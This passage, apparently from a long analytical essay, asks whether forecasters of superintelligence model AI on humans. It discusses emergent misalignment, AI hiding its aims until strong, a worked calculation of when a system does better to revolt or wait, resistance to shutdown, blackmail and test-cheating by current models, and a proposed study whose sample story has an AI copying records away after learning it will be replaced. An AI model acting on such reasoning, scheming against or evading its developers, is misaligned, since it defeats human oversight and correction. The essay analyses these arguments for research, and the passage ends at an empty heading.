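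AI 2027 then says, "at the risk of anthropomorphizing", that Agent-4 treats everything else as an annoying constraint, like a chief executive who obeys regulations only as far as he must. This comparison closely fits Chiang's view that Silicon Valley had imagined superintelligence in its own image. But AI 2027 acknowledges the anthropomorphism openly, and makes the comparison only after giving an explanation based on training. An AI that valued success above honesty would have reason to shape its successor even if rules never annoyed it.

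The comparison to a chief executive may still influence what readers expect of Agent-4. A chief executive who dislikes regulations usually wants to be rich or admired, and might be content with a comfortable life once the business had made enough money. Nothing in Agent-4's training suggests that it would ever be content. The scenario is also a story, the kind of text that may have prompted students to give God human limits. But Agent-4 works as many copies at once, so the scenario avoids the most common of those limits.

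The group's forecasts of when such AI will arrive depend much less on motives. In *AI 2027*, AI overtakes the best human AI researchers in 2027. One method behind the group's original timeline extended METR's trend in the length of tasks AI can complete, which requires no assumption about what the AI wants. The forecasters could keep the same date even if Agent-4 had no interest in power, as long as it did the research it was given.

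A human model could still affect the date if forecasters assume that an AI that writes excellent code and runs experiments quickly will also have a good sense of which experiments are worth running. People with the first two skills often have the third, but assuming the same of AI means inferring a whole human profile from a few measured skills. Extending the trend in task length does not avoid this problem, because an AI might complete long tasks that people set for it and still be poor at choosing experiments.

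Forecasting human extinction requires predicting both when AI will arrive and what it would do with its abilities. Modeling the AI on a human could greatly affect predictions of what it would do. Two forecasters might agree that superhuman AI will arrive in 2027 but disagree completely about the danger, because one expects training to produce a ruthless executive and the other a conscientious assistant.

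### A result that people did not predict

Predictions about AI behaviour are more revealing when people make them before they know the result. Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues found that training a model to write insecure code can make it malicious in other ways, which they named "emergent misalignment" in 2025. In 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, Evans recalls that the team asked people to predict the outcome without telling them that it had already found something surprising, and that these people did not expect the result. Evans also knew of no earlier theory that had predicted it, and thought that it surprised most researchers.

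In hindsight, the result is easy to explain by thinking of the AI as a person. If researchers habitually thought of AI systems as people with characters, one might expect at least some of them to have predicted it. Their surprise suggests that they were thinking of something else, perhaps a program that learns to do only what its trainers show it.

But someone using a human model probably would not have predicted the result so clearly in advance. People can be dishonest in one part of life and decent in others. A used-car dealer who hides faults from buyers may be a loyal friend, and would probably be horrified to hear praise for the Nazis, which the trained models sometimes gave. A researcher with such people in mind could have expected the model to write bad code but otherwise stay helpful.

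Evans's own explanation relies on the text that models learn from, as well as on human character. An assistant that is malicious only when writing a particular kind of code would have what Evans calls "a very weird personality", which hardly appears in that text. A generally malicious character is much more common, so the model can fit the new training more easily by adopting one. A researcher predicting the result this way would have had to consider which characters are common in writing, not just how people behave, since villains in fiction are often more consistently villainous than dishonest people in real life.

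The details fit this explanation fairly well, at least in hindsight. When the team trained the model on similar code without the security flaws, the misalignment disappeared. Weaker models showed much less of it after training on the insecure code, and Evans suggests they may not have understood what was wrong with giving a trusting user code with a hidden flaw. Passing on bad code without noticing the flaw is a sign of carelessness rather than malice. But other narrow kinds of bad behaviour did produce broad misalignment in weaker models, and 80,000 Hours quotes Evans as saying nobody fully understands why models differ.

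The survey is weak evidence. Evans calls it "a little survey" and gives no figures or details of who took part. A person can also be surprised by a result they had thought possible. Someone who had always expected training to have strange side effects might say the result was the kind of thing they had in mind, even if they had not predicted malice in particular.

Evans gives another example, in which the people involved had a practical reason to get the prediction right. Anthropic trained some models to answer every request, including requests for help with crimes, to test how dangerous its models' abilities were. It meant these models to be purely helpful, but they turned out to have some malicious tendencies of their own, and according to Evans the people using them inside the company had not realized this. An employer who hired someone willing to help anyone with any crime would surely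 have wondered what else that person would do.

This is a single case, and Anthropic's staff may have considered the possibility and thought it unlikely. Still, this case and the survey together make it harder to believe that AI researchers always think of their systems as people. In both cases, researchers seem to have missed a useful warning that they would have had if they had modeled the system on a human, or at least on human characters.

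Both cases concern language models that researchers could train, question and modify. Someone who works with such a model every day may find it natural to think of it as a program, but still imagine a person when asked what a superintelligence would do, because there is no superintelligent program to examine. So a researcher who didn't expect a chatbot trained on bad code to become malicious could still be confident that a superintelligence would be ambitious.

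## What AI papers and arguments about superintelligence assume

Surveys record what researchers say when asked how human they think AI is. If researchers picture AI as a person without meaning to, their papers and books might show it, either in their choice of words or in arguments that work only if the machine thinks as people do. Several teams have counted such wording. Nobody seems to have checked the arguments as systematically, though a simple test can locate the steps where assumptions about human minds may be filling a gap in the reasoning.

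### Counting human words

In *AnthroScore*, Cheng, Gligorić and colleagues (2024) devised an automatic measure of how human a sentence makes a piece of technology sound. It relies on English speakers calling people "he" or "she" and things "it". A program hides the mention of the technology, and a language model estimates how likely each pronoun is to fill the gap. The score is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the human pronouns' total probability to that of the non-human pronouns.

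The probabilities in these examples are invented. If the language model gives the human pronouns a probability of 0.30 and the non-human ones 0.10 for the sentence "The model refused to answer", the ratio is 3 and the score is about 1.1. For "The model outperforms the baseline", probabilities of 0.01 and 0.25 would give a ratio of 0.04 and a score of about −3.2. A score of zero means that both kinds of pronoun fit equally well.

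Most sentences in research papers resemble the second example. In a random sample the average score was −3.28, meaning "it" was about 27 times as likely as "he" or "she". But Cheng and colleagues scored about 600,000 computer science and statistics abstracts from 2007 to 2023 and found that the average had risen over time. Papers about language models scored higher than other papers, and news headlines scored higher than the research they reported.

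*Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (Ibrahim and Cheng, 2025) extended the count to more recent papers. The share of computer-science abstracts with at least one sentence scoring above zero rose from 34 per cent in January 2023 to 40 per cent in December 2024. Among papers on large language models, it rose from just over 40 per cent to 48 per cent. One such sentence is enough for an abstract to count, so the share could also rise because authors mention their models more often.

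People who label sentences by hand get quite different totals. For *Exploring Supervised Approaches to the Detection of Anthropomorphic Language* (2025), Shardlow, Williams and colleagues had three students label the abstracts of about 600 papers from a leading language-technology conference in 2022. They separated ambiguous wording, such as "the model learned", from explicit wording, such as "the model understands". In the paper's detailed counts, 64 per cent of the abstracts contained at least one of the two, although its summary gives 74 per cent. Only 12.6 per cent contained explicit wording.

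Ibrahim and Cheng's automatic method, AnthroScore, gives 11 per cent for a wider collection of language-technology papers from the same year. That is close to the figure for explicit wording, but AnthroScore's results correlated only weakly (0.19) with the students' labels, so the two methods may be identifying different abstracts. Shardlow and colleagues also trained a program on the labels, and it too found human wording increasing at every conference they examined up to 2023. The upward trend is therefore better supported than any of the percentages. No count seems to cover papers from 2025 or 2026.

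### What the words leave open

Ibrahim and Cheng hold that this vocabulary reflects "deeper anthropomorphic conceptualizations", which would make it evidence of a working model. The scores give some reason to doubt this. One of the high-scoring sentences that Cheng and colleagues list begins, "Large language models don't actually think and tend to make elementary mistakes". The writer is denying that the machine has a human trait, but the sentence scores high because thinking and making mistakes are things people do, and a pronoun test doesn't detect the denial.

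The method also misses some obvious cases. If an author writes "conscious AI systems", the program hides the whole phrase, including "conscious", and evaluates only the remaining words. Lonke, Bloem and Sommerauer (2025), in *AnthroSet*, tested the method on sentences that credit an AI with something humans have, such as "ChatGPT's cognitive abilities", and it detected fewer than 2 per cent of them.

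Even a perfect detector of anthropomorphic language would partly measure a field's writing habits. Cheng and colleagues note that papers on statistical methodology score among the lowest for anthropomorphism, although statisticians use many of the same tools as machine-learning researchers. A statistician who "fits" a model to data may be doing the same calculation as a machine-learning researcher who says the model "learns" from it. A young researcher who writes "learns" may only be copying older colleagues.

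Some authors add a disclaimer when they use human terms. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* gives the example of the 2022 paper that popularized "chain-of-thought" prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering. The paper leaves open whether the network is really reasoning, but its title says the method "Elicits Reasoning". Another team says in a footnote that it uses words such as "thought" and "deception" "without implying human-like neural mechanisms". Such a footnote records the view the authors profess, but it can't show how they pictured the model when they designed the experiment.

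Human wording might still matter if it gave readers a human picture of AI. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this with 815 people in the United States. They found that human wording had little or no effect on answers to questions about AI, including whether people might become unable to turn off advanced AI. Participants answered the questions before and after reading an article. Some read that nobody understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while others read the same article with "the mechanisms behind them" in place of those words.

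Another group read articles warning of catastrophe. Their views changed substantially, and when they later described a conversation between a person and a chatbot, they used more human language than before. Fear of AI may therefore lead people to describe it in human terms. If so, a frightened forecaster's wording could be a result of the forecast rather than its cause. However, Hou and colleagues left the articles' wording unedited, so readers may simply have picked it up. The experiment also lasted a single session and tested members of the public, so it is weak evidence about researchers who have used these words for years.

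Researchers' choice of methods is better evidence of how they think about AI than their vocabulary is. Ibrahim and Cheng argue that researchers had language models work through problems in words partly because people seem to reason that way. Another team instead fed a model's internal state directly back into it, so that it could take intermediate steps without turning them into text. Researchers who never considered this option may have been relying on an analogy with people. But they also had practical reasons to use words, since language models learn from text and the method worked. This example, like most of what the counts cover, concerns present systems, not superintelligence.

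### Restating an argument without the person

The reasoning in a forecast about superintelligence can reveal more about anthropomorphism than the wording does. The substitution test removes the human terms from an argument to see what is left. It replaces "the AI" with "a process that picks the action scoring highest on measure M", where M might be the number of chess games won or paperclips made, and it replaces each human verb with a statement about scores and predictions.

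A step *follows* if the process would do the same thing for the reason given. It *needs a premise* if adding a statement about M, the training or the surroundings would make it follow. It *fails* if only assuming a human trait would make it follow. For example, "The AI would look for a faster method" follows whenever a faster method raises the score. "The AI would get bored" fails because nothing in the process corresponds to boredom.

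The claim that an AI would hide its aims until it was strong sounds much like a human conspiracy, so it is a good one to work through in full. Yudkowsky and Soares make a version of it in an appendix to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, replying to the objection that AI may become powerful only slowly. They compare AIs to enslaved dragons and argue that however slowly the dragons grow, once mature "they will all look at each other and nod and then roast you". *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) quotes the passage to attack it.

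In the longer argument that the story implies, the dragons want something their keepers would refuse them. They know they are too weak to take it, so they behave well and hide their intentions, then revolt together once they can win.

Saying that the process wants something forbidden means that M differs from what its overseers intended. The argument assumes this difference without establishing it, so it needs a premise about training.

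The conclusion that the process will behave well while it is weak follows only if the process predicts that its overseers would defeat an early revolt and M counts results far into the future. If M counts only the result of today's task, the process gains nothing by waiting.

Concealment is harder to restate. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes the case for expecting scheming and deception as "intrinsically intentional", because an agent without beliefs can't mislead anyone. The restated argument replaces beliefs with predictions. The process predicts that the overseers would change M if they discovered it, and that the altered process would do worse by the present M, so hiding M scores higher. But the same paper notes that a language model's beliefs change easily with the context, and that models readily respond to the description of a situation by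 playing a role. An argument that an AI would carry out a plot lasting years must therefore assume that M and the predictions stay the same from one context to the next. People can easily forget this assumption when they imagine human plotters, because human plotters remember what they are plotting.

Whether a system does better to wait "until strong" before revolting depends on the odds. Suppose, for illustration, that a revolt has a 5 per cent chance of success today and would have a 60 per cent chance in a year. If the developers have a 30 per cent chance of replacing the system in the meantime, waiting succeeds 42 per cent of the time, so the system does better to wait. If the chance of replacement is 95 per cent, waiting succeeds only 3 per cent of the time, so the system does better to revolt now, while it is weak. The difference matters in practice because failed early revolts would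 warn people of the danger, and someone who imagines a patient conspirator may not expect any warning.

Two AI processes that score outcomes by different measures have no loyalty to each other as fellow captives, and either could gain by betraying the other. They would cooperate if a joint revolt scored well on both measures, which is plausible for copies of one system. Yudkowsky and Soares may have had copies in mind. But readers expect captive dragons to side with one another against their keepers, as human prisoners might, so the image lets them accept the alliance without asking why the AIs would cooperate.

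The table applies the same test to five other arguments. Omohundro makes the fullest case that an AI would resist shutdown. He also suggests that a criminal machine might accept law-abiding goals to avoid confinement. The claim that a superintelligence would prefer trade to conquest extends that suggestion.

| Argument | What still follows | What needs an added premise | What fails |
|---|---|---|---|
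| An AI would resist shutdown (Omohundro) | The process stays on if it can and if doing so scores higher | M gives too little credit for accepting shutdown | Nothing, unless the forecaster adds a fear of death |
| Human evolution shows that training yields unintended goals (Yudkowsky and Soares) | Selecting for one thing can produce something that pursues another | AI training resembles evolution in whatever respect caused this | Nothing |
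| Intelligence brings no wish to dominate (LeCun and Zador) | Skill at raising M does not make power part of M | Control would not help to raise M, or M reliably rewards obedience | Nothing |
| A very intelligent system would see that a foolish goal is foolish (Chiang) | The process can predict that people would call M foolish | Nothing | The process gives up M for that reason |
| A superintelligence would prefer trade to conquest (extending Omohundro) | The process accepts a deal that scores higher than a fight | People have something useful to M and can withhold it | The process honours the deal out of loyalty after people lose their leverage |

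Both arguments have weaknesses, and neither is clearly stronger. LeCun and Zador are right that skill at reaching goals doesn't include a wish for power, but a process can take power without wishing for it if power raises its score. People who take power usually want it, which may make this possibility easy to miss. The argument that the process would resist shutdown assumes that M gives too little weight to obedience. A forecaster who imagines a person clinging to life may not ask whether developers could give obedience more weight.

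Chiang's argument is the only one whose main step fails, because the process, like the machine that valued only strawberries, has no other standard for judging its goal. If M already rewarded whatever sensible people approve of, the system would never have had the foolish goal.

The argument about trade depends on what people could withhold. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, discussing the essay by Barnett and colleagues, observed that humans rely on other organisms that can't use our dependence as leverage. For example, we don't bargain with our gut bacteria. A superintelligence would have a reason to pay human workers if it needed them and they could refuse to work, but it would lose that reason once it had robots to do the work.

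### The evolution analogy

Yudkowsky and Soares use human evolution as evidence of what training can do. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, and it would have been hard to predict from this that their descendants would enjoy ice cream. AI developers train networks by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a network to improve its performance. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the result to be just as hard to predict, and they conclude that a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own". The argument doesn't attribute any human trait to the AI, and it is compatible with a machine that doesn't resemble a person at all.

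Human evolution shows that selecting for one thing can produce a creature that pursues another, but doesn't by itself establish how often this happens, so "vanishingly unlikely" needs much more support than the analogy provides.

Barnett and colleagues argue that natural selection and gradient descent differ in an important way, because natural selection can change only an animal's genes, which contain nothing the animal learns during its life, while gradient descent adjusts all the parameters of the network that will act. They compare evolution to training a program that then trains its own network. People would expect surprises from that second network, but could learn little from them about a network they had trained directly.

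They think that a person's upbringing is a closer parallel. If a culture universally regards lending money at interest as immoral, one can predict that a child raised in it will too. The example is less reassuring than they intend. Medieval merchants brought up with that belief still found many ways to charge interest, so their upbringing predicted their stated views better than their conduct.

A commenter on the forum disputed the difference in control. Gradient descent adjusts every parameter, but it uses a simple measure of error and a standard update rule, which would easily fit into DNA. Developers could in principle specify what they want in great detail, but in practice, the commenter wrote, they "define some loss functions on vibes and see what works".

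Both points can be true, because Barnett and colleagues describe where the correction is applied, while the commenter describes how well it expresses what people want. A teacher who can correct every line of a pupil's essay will still produce a bad writer if they reward the wrong things. Another commenter described a simulated cyclist from 1998 that had this problem. The researchers rewarded it for riding towards a goal but forgot to penalize it for riding away, so it rode in circles.

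The cyclist, however, did what its reward encouraged, and Yudkowsky and Soares need cases in which a system learns something that its training didn't directly reward. The models that became broadly malicious after training on insecure code are closer to such cases. They are evidence that training can have unintended results, but also that those results need not be alien, since the best available explanation is that the models adopted a familiar kind of human character.

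### Parables and premises

Barnett and colleagues object more broadly that the book relies on parables and analogies instead of evidence. Nearly every chapter opens with an allegory or is fiction, and one of the three parts is a story about an AI named Sable. The chapter on why AI would acquire the wrong goals includes a dialogue of about 800 words between two aliens observing the Earth, and over 1,400 words about an imaginary company and its AI, Mink. They say the chapter cites almost no research on real systems. They call the book's method closer to theology than to science because it uses long chains of reasoning about beings that nobody has observed.

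They are not neutral, since they run an AI company, Mechanize, and they begin by noting that critics accuse their work of endangering the world. But their complaint is relevant here for a reason they don't give. Students who followed stories about God and Uncomp added human limits to both, and Westh argued that the stories prompted them to. Readers of a book full of stories about AIs may likewise fill in human traits, even though Yudkowsky and Soares warn them against it. This would show how readers picture AI, not how Yudkowsky and Soares reason about it, because they could have chosen the parables only to explain conclusions they had reached by other means.

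One commenter replied that many arguments about AI risk have to rely on logic because the dangerous behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable. If a person can think of a way for a system to deceive its trainers, a superhuman system presumably could too, so in the commenter's view, asking to observe such behaviour now misses the point. This is a fair defence of arguing from logic, but under the substitution test most of these arguments depend on premises about training, many of which researchers can investigate with existing systems.

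Another commenter thought the dispute about alien preferences was a distraction, because a single superintelligent human would also be dangerous. On this view, an AI's goals need only differ from most people's for it to be dangerous. Someone else replied that alien preferences are still central to the argument Yudkowsky and Soares make.

The two sides also disagree about what the behaviour of current systems shows. Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of behaviour as signs of "alien drives", including blackmail by Claude Opus 4, cheating on programming tasks and extreme flattery by ChatGPT. Barnett and colleagues reply that all six are distinctly human. If that is right, Yudkowsky and Soares say that AI is alien while citing evidence that it resembles us.

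But behaviour that looks human need not have a human cause. Blackmail that kept a system running could raise its score on almost any M, and a program that cheats on its tests is somewhat like the cyclist going in circles. Flattery could come from imitating flatterers or from a measure based on users' approval. The list therefore fits both an alien and a human account. Better evidence would come from situations in which a person and the process would act differently.

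Barnett and colleagues also rely on a human model at one point. Yudkowsky and Soares say that an AI's friendliness is weak evidence of its motives, because developers trained it to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues answer that one could be equally suspicious of a coworker who brings in homemade cookies, since the cookies might be poisoned. But we trust the coworker largely because we know that very few people are poisoners, and that knowledge doesn't cover an AI produced by training. The comparison therefore assumes, without arguing for it, that AIs' motives are distributed roughly as people's are. That may be true, and Barnett and colleagues say they think current AI behaves in human ways, so their reasoning matches what they profess.

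Their objection to the claim that people will have only one chance to get a superintelligence right is stronger. They expect AIs to spend a long period, like Microsoft, too strong to switch off easily and too weak to take over the world. During that time, people could find and correct faults, as OpenAI did between GPT-1 and GPT-5. This argument doesn't depend on AIs being like humans, but it does depend on their faults being visible, which the argument about hidden aims denies. People would learn little during this period if every system waited patiently, but they could learn a great deal if some systems acted early because they expected their developers to replace them.

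### How far to trust the marks

The marks depend on who assigns them. That person has to decide what the steps of a loosely written argument are, and a sympathetic reader will supply a missing premise that a hostile reader counts as a failure. The choice of M also matters. Taking over the world looks useful if M is the number of paperclips ever made, but much less so if M is finishing one assigned task by Friday and then stopping. An analyst who already fears AI may choose paperclips without considering other goals.

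Only one analyst has marked these six arguments, so the table reflects that person's reading. A proper test would need several coders to independently apply written rules to arguments with the names and final conclusions removed. It would also need a systematic way of choosing the arguments, since six others might have given a different result.

Even then, the coders might not agree. Lonke and colleagues had annotators with expertise in linguistics do an easier task, judging whether sentences attribute human traits to AI. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. In one set of sentences, kappa was 0.92 for the clear cases alone and 0.39 with the doubtful ones included. In another set, which had more doubtful cases, it was 0.60 and 0.22. Most disputed steps in arguments about superintelligence would be doubtful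 cases.

The test also assumes that an AI is a process that always picks the highest-scoring action on one fixed measure. This is an idealization, and today's language models may be closer to characters from human writing. If a superintelligence resembled a sensible adult, it might well recognize that its goal was foolish and drop it, as Chiang expected. A forecast that fails the test may therefore still be true, but it relies on the machine being like a person, and whoever makes it should be willing to say so.

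## An experiment that would test AI researchers directly

Nobody seems to have published or preregistered an experiment that compares what AI researchers profess about superintelligence with how they reason about it. Several recent studies contain parts of one. Hou and colleagues varied the wording of articles and measured whether readers' opinions of AI changed. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) reports four preregistered experiments in which 2,702 people reacted to descriptions of an AI as autonomous, sentient, both or neither. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), participants rated 14 AIs and 12 other things for agency and experience. All three mostly measured what people say about AI when asked, so the experiment would also need a measure of how they reason about it.

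He, Shorrer and Xia (2025) came closer to the other half of this experiment in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*. Participants first made economic choices involving matters such as risk, patience and generosity. They then predicted what GPT-4o would choose on behalf of a human user, and earned a bonus if they came close. In every problem, the average prediction was much nearer to the average human choice than to GPT-4o's. People also tended to predict that the AI would choose what they had chosen themselves, and those with more experience of AI predicted no more accurately. But the participants were not AI researchers. It was also reasonable for them to start from what a human would choose, because GPT-4o had learned from human text and was choosing for a human.

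An experiment on AI researchers could combine this method with Barrett and Keil's stories and Barlev's timed statements. Nobody has run this experiment, and its AI, sample story and example scores are invented.

### What would count as an intrusion

There is no shared doctrine about what a superintelligence would be like, so nobody can confirm that a researcher is wrong to expect one to resent being replaced. Barlev, by contrast, could ask officials at the students' churches whether the students would have come across the beliefs he was testing.

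The experiment can instead check respondents' answers against a description of one particular AI and against what they themselves say about it. The description might read:

> Tolva is an AI that runs a country's water supply and outperforms the best people at nearly every mental task. It learned by trial and error from simulations and sensor readings, and never from anything people had written or said. Its training rewarded only the amount of clean water it would deliver over thirty years. It runs as ten thousand copies at once, which share whatever they learn. A separate program translates its messages into plain English without adding anything.

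The description says that Tolva has not learned from human writing, because respondents could reasonably expect an AI that had done so to pick up human ways. It also avoids labels such as "autonomous". *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* dropped such labels from its last experiment because the words alone might have called up participants' existing ideas. The experimenters would then use a short quiz to check that respondents had understood the description, as Barrett and Keil did with Uncomp.

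A questionnaire would record respondents' professed views by asking whether superintelligent AIs in general would have certain human traits, and then whether Tolva would have each trait that the stories test. Respondents could answer "yes", "no" or "unsure". Half of them, chosen at random, would complete the questionnaire before the stories and half afterwards. Answering first may remind people of what they profess, as it seems to have done for Barrett and Keil's students, while answering last lets the stories influence their answers. Comparing the two groups would allow the experimenters to measure both effects.

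An answer would count as an intrusion only if the respondent remembers a human trait that the story did not mention, that the description gives no reason to expect, and that the same respondent has said Tolva would not have. Someone who says that Tolva would resent being replaced, and then remembers it resenting this, sees Tolva as humanlike but is being consistent, so the answer would not count. Traits the respondent is unsure about would not count either.

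Suppose the stories test for 24 human traits, and one researcher says that Tolva would lack 20 of them. For 12 of those 20, or 60 per cent, the researcher correctly answers that the stories did not mention the trait. The researcher also judges 90 per cent of the factual statements correctly. Dividing the first percentage by the second, as Barrett and Keil did, gives an adjusted score of 0.67.

The experimenters should report mental limits separately from motives and social habits. In the description, Tolva runs as ten thousand copies, so a respondent who remembers it being too busy to answer has contradicted the description as well as their questionnaire answers. The description does not include anything about resentment, so a respondent who adds resentment to a story has contradicted only their own professed view, and may have changed their mind between the two tasks.

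### A sample story

Respondents would hear eight stories of about 90 words each. After each one they would judge nine statements, as in Barrett and Keil's story-recall task. One story might be:

> It had rained in the hills for three days. Tolva was repairing a pump at the northern reservoir when Ruth, an engineer, sent a message from the control room. Her team had decided that another operator would take over Tolva's work in the morning. Tolva was still repairing the pump, but before long Tolva asked which operator they had chosen. Ruth sent a four-page file. During the night Tolva copied the reservoir's records to a building across the river. By dawn the pump was working and the rain had stopped.

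| Statement | Was it in the story? | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| It had rained for three days. | Yes | Memory for facts |
| The pump was at the southern reservoir. | No | Memory for facts |
| Ruth's file was ten pages long. | No | Memory for facts |
| Tolva asked which operator the team had chosen. | Yes | Memory for facts |
| Tolva copied the records to a building across the river. | Yes | Memory for facts |
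| Tolva stopped repairing the pump to answer Ruth. | No | A mental limit |
| Tolva resented the team's decision. | No | A motive |
| Tolva thanked Ruth for the file. | No | A social habit |
| Tolva copied the records to protect the water supply. | No | A reason based on Tolva's goal |

The last statement is for people who say they use human words as shorthand. The story does not explain why Tolva copied the records, and many respondents will supply a reason. Someone who reasons from Tolva's goal may remember that the copies were meant to protect the water supply. That memory is also false, but it would not count as an intrusion, because a respondent can form it without modeling Tolva on a human.

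The story includes "though" and "before long", the prompting words that Westh objected to. A neutral version of the sentence containing them would read "Two minutes later, Tolva asked which operator they had chosen." Each respondent would hear four stories with such prompting words and four without, and the experimenters would vary which stories had them. If respondents added human limits only to the stories with prompting words, the limits would have come from the wording.

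Other respondents would hear the same stories, but with Tolva as a human engineer, a company or an extraterrestrial. Each version of Tolva would need its own description. The stories never call Tolva "it", so that the same wording fits every version.

The human version shows whether a story can be used to detect a trait at all. "Tolva resented the team's decision" is blunter than any of Barrett and Keil's statements, and people may find it easy to reject. If they seldom remember even a human Tolva resenting the decision, a low figure for the AI would be little evidence that they don't attribute resentment to it.

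A company pursues goals and does many things at once, but it is not a single person. If respondents add limits to the AI but not to the company, they are probably imagining the AI as an individual. The extraterrestrial has an evolved mind, and Bostrom thinks such a mind might well resent people who take advantage of it. Researchers who accept his argument should therefore attribute fewer human motives to the AI than to the extraterrestrial.

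The experiment also needs a second AI, identical to Tolva except that it learned from an enormous amount of human writing. Researchers who think human writing makes AI humanlike should treat the two differently.

### Timed statements and forecasts

For the timed task, the experimenters would write statements in groups of four, as Barlev did. One group might be:

- "Tolva can answer one message in a minute" is true of a person and true of Tolva.
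- "Tolva can't answer one message in a minute" is false of both.
- "Tolva can't answer a thousand messages in a minute" is true of a person but false of Tolva.
- "Tolva can answer a thousand messages in a minute" is false of a person but true of Tolva.

If a human picture of Tolva interferes, respondents should be slower or less accurate on the last two statements. Asking people to hurry may not be enough to reveal this. In Barlev's first experiment, telling people to hurry made no difference to their accuracy, so he set time limits in the second. He tested the statements on 15 people and set the limit for each statement at its average reading time plus two standard deviations, which came to 3.3 seconds for a typical statement.

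The timed task is better for testing assumptions about Tolva's limits than about its motives, because the description specifies what Tolva can do but not what it feels. For motives, the experimenters could treat the respondent's own questionnaire answer as the correct one. They could then compare how long the respondent takes to reject "Tolva resents its engineers" and "The pump resents its engineers". A longer time for Tolva would show only that a humanlike picture of it comes to mind, which may not affect a researcher's forecasts.

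Respondents would therefore also forecast what Tolva would do. Half of them would have the description on the screen throughout, and the rest would have to remember it. Some questions would have answers that follow from the description, such as whether a flood in the south would distract Tolva from a broken valve in the north. Answering yes would be a mistake, whatever real superintelligences turn out to be like. If respondents make more such mistakes when they cannot see the description, they are probably using what they know about people in place of the details they have forgotten.

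Respondents would also estimate the probability that Tolva tries to prevent the handover. Some would read that the new operator is an exact copy of Tolva, with the same goal. Others would read that the new operator's training rewarded it for generating as much electricity as possible from the dams. Respondents who reason from Tolva's goal should expect much less resistance to the copy, while those who imagine Tolva as a person losing a job would expect resistance in both cases. Each respondent should see only one version, because seeing both would reveal what the experiment is testing.

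The method that He and colleagues used can also measure whether respondents project their own preferences onto Tolva. In their model, a person's prediction of what an AI will choose is

prediction = ρ × own choice + (1 − ρ) × average human choice + r × bias

where "bias" means how far the AI's actual choice lies from the average human one. The number r measures how much of that difference people anticipate, and ρ measures how far they project their own choice onto the AI. Nobody can calculate r for Tolva, because Tolva does not exist and has made no choices. But everyone is predicting the behaviour of the same Tolva, so ρ can be estimated by comparing respondents with one another.

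Suppose the question is how much of this year's water Tolva would hold back in case of a drought. One respondent would personally hold back 20 per cent and predicts that Tolva would hold back 35. Another would hold back 60 per cent and predicts 45. Their own choices differ by 40 points and their predictions by 10, so ρ is 10/40, or 0.25. A real estimate would use many respondents and several questions.

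Respondents might also predict their own choice because they think it is the best way to deliver water, which would be sensible reasoning rather than projection. To separate the two, the experimenters could ask how respondents would divide a windfall between this year and next. Someone's patience with their own money should have no bearing on what Tolva does with a reservoir. A study by He and colleagues found that people's predictions about AI followed their own choices in both the same problem and related ones.

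### How many people it would need

The number of people needed depends on the size of the difference the experiment is meant to detect, compared with how much individuals vary. If d is the difference between two groups divided by the standard deviation, the number needed in each group is roughly

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5 per cent limit on false alarms. The 0.84 sets the experiment's power, its chance of detecting the difference if it is real, at 80 per cent.

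In Barrett and Keil's first study, adjusted scores for God and Uncomp differed by about 0.15. The standard deviations in their second study ranged from 0.13 to 0.28 across the five groups, so 0.20 is a reasonable guess. The effect size (d) is then 0.75, and each group needs about 28 people. Barrett and Keil had 15 in each group, which would give only about an even chance of detecting a difference this large.

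AI researchers may show a smaller effect than students. If d is 0.3, each group needs about 175 people. The comparison between stories with and without prompting words should need fewer people, because every respondent hears both kinds.

Testing whether researchers distinguish the AI from the human engineer more sharply than laypeople do needs a larger sample. The test compares two differences, each with its own random error, so each of the four groups has to be twice as large, with about 56 people if d is 0.75 and about 350 if it is 0.3. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* roughly doubled the sample for its fourth experiment because the third had been too small to test such effects.

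AI researchers are hard to recruit. When Dreksler and colleagues invited 9,407 of them to take a survey, only 502 (about 5 per cent) finished, even though each person who finished received a $50 voucher. At that rate, two groups of 175 researchers would require about 6,600 emails and $17,500 in vouchers. Testing all five versions of Tolva on researchers, with 175 per version, would require about 16,400 emails. A team without that many addresses could test researchers on only the two AI versions and laypeople on the other three, but it would not learn whether researchers treat an AI differently from an extraterrestrial.

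### What each view predicts

| View | What researchers should do | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The gap exists and misleads researchers | Remember traits they have denied, even in neutrally worded stories, and contradict the description more often when they can't see it | They judge statements about denied traits as accurately as facts, and their forecasts fit the description whether or not they can see it |
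| Human words are shorthand | Add reasons based on Tolva's goal but not resentment or thanks, and expect much less resistance when an exact copy takes over | They add resentment as often as goal-based reasons, and expect as much resistance to the copy as to the other system |
| The human model is largely right | Openly expect human traits in the AI that learned from human writing, and far fewer in the one that did not | They give both AIs the same human traits |

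The last row tests whether researchers use the human model for the reason its defenders give. It can't show whether the model is right, because that depends on what real systems do.

Some results would support parts of two views. Researchers might add human traits to the stories and still make forecasts that follow from Tolva's goal. How they follow a story would then differ from what they profess, but the difference would not distort their forecasts. They might also avoid giving Tolva human limits, because they know how software works, yet still give it human motives. Individuals will differ too, so the experimenters should publish the whole range of scores, not just the averages.

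Some of the shorthand view's predictions are that there will be no difference, for instance between researchers' accuracy on denied traits and on facts. An ordinary significance test cannot support such a prediction, because a non-significant result may only mean that the experiment was too small. Hou and colleagues therefore used Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit an effect and no effect. These can favour "no effect" or show that the data are inconclusive.

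### What could go wrong

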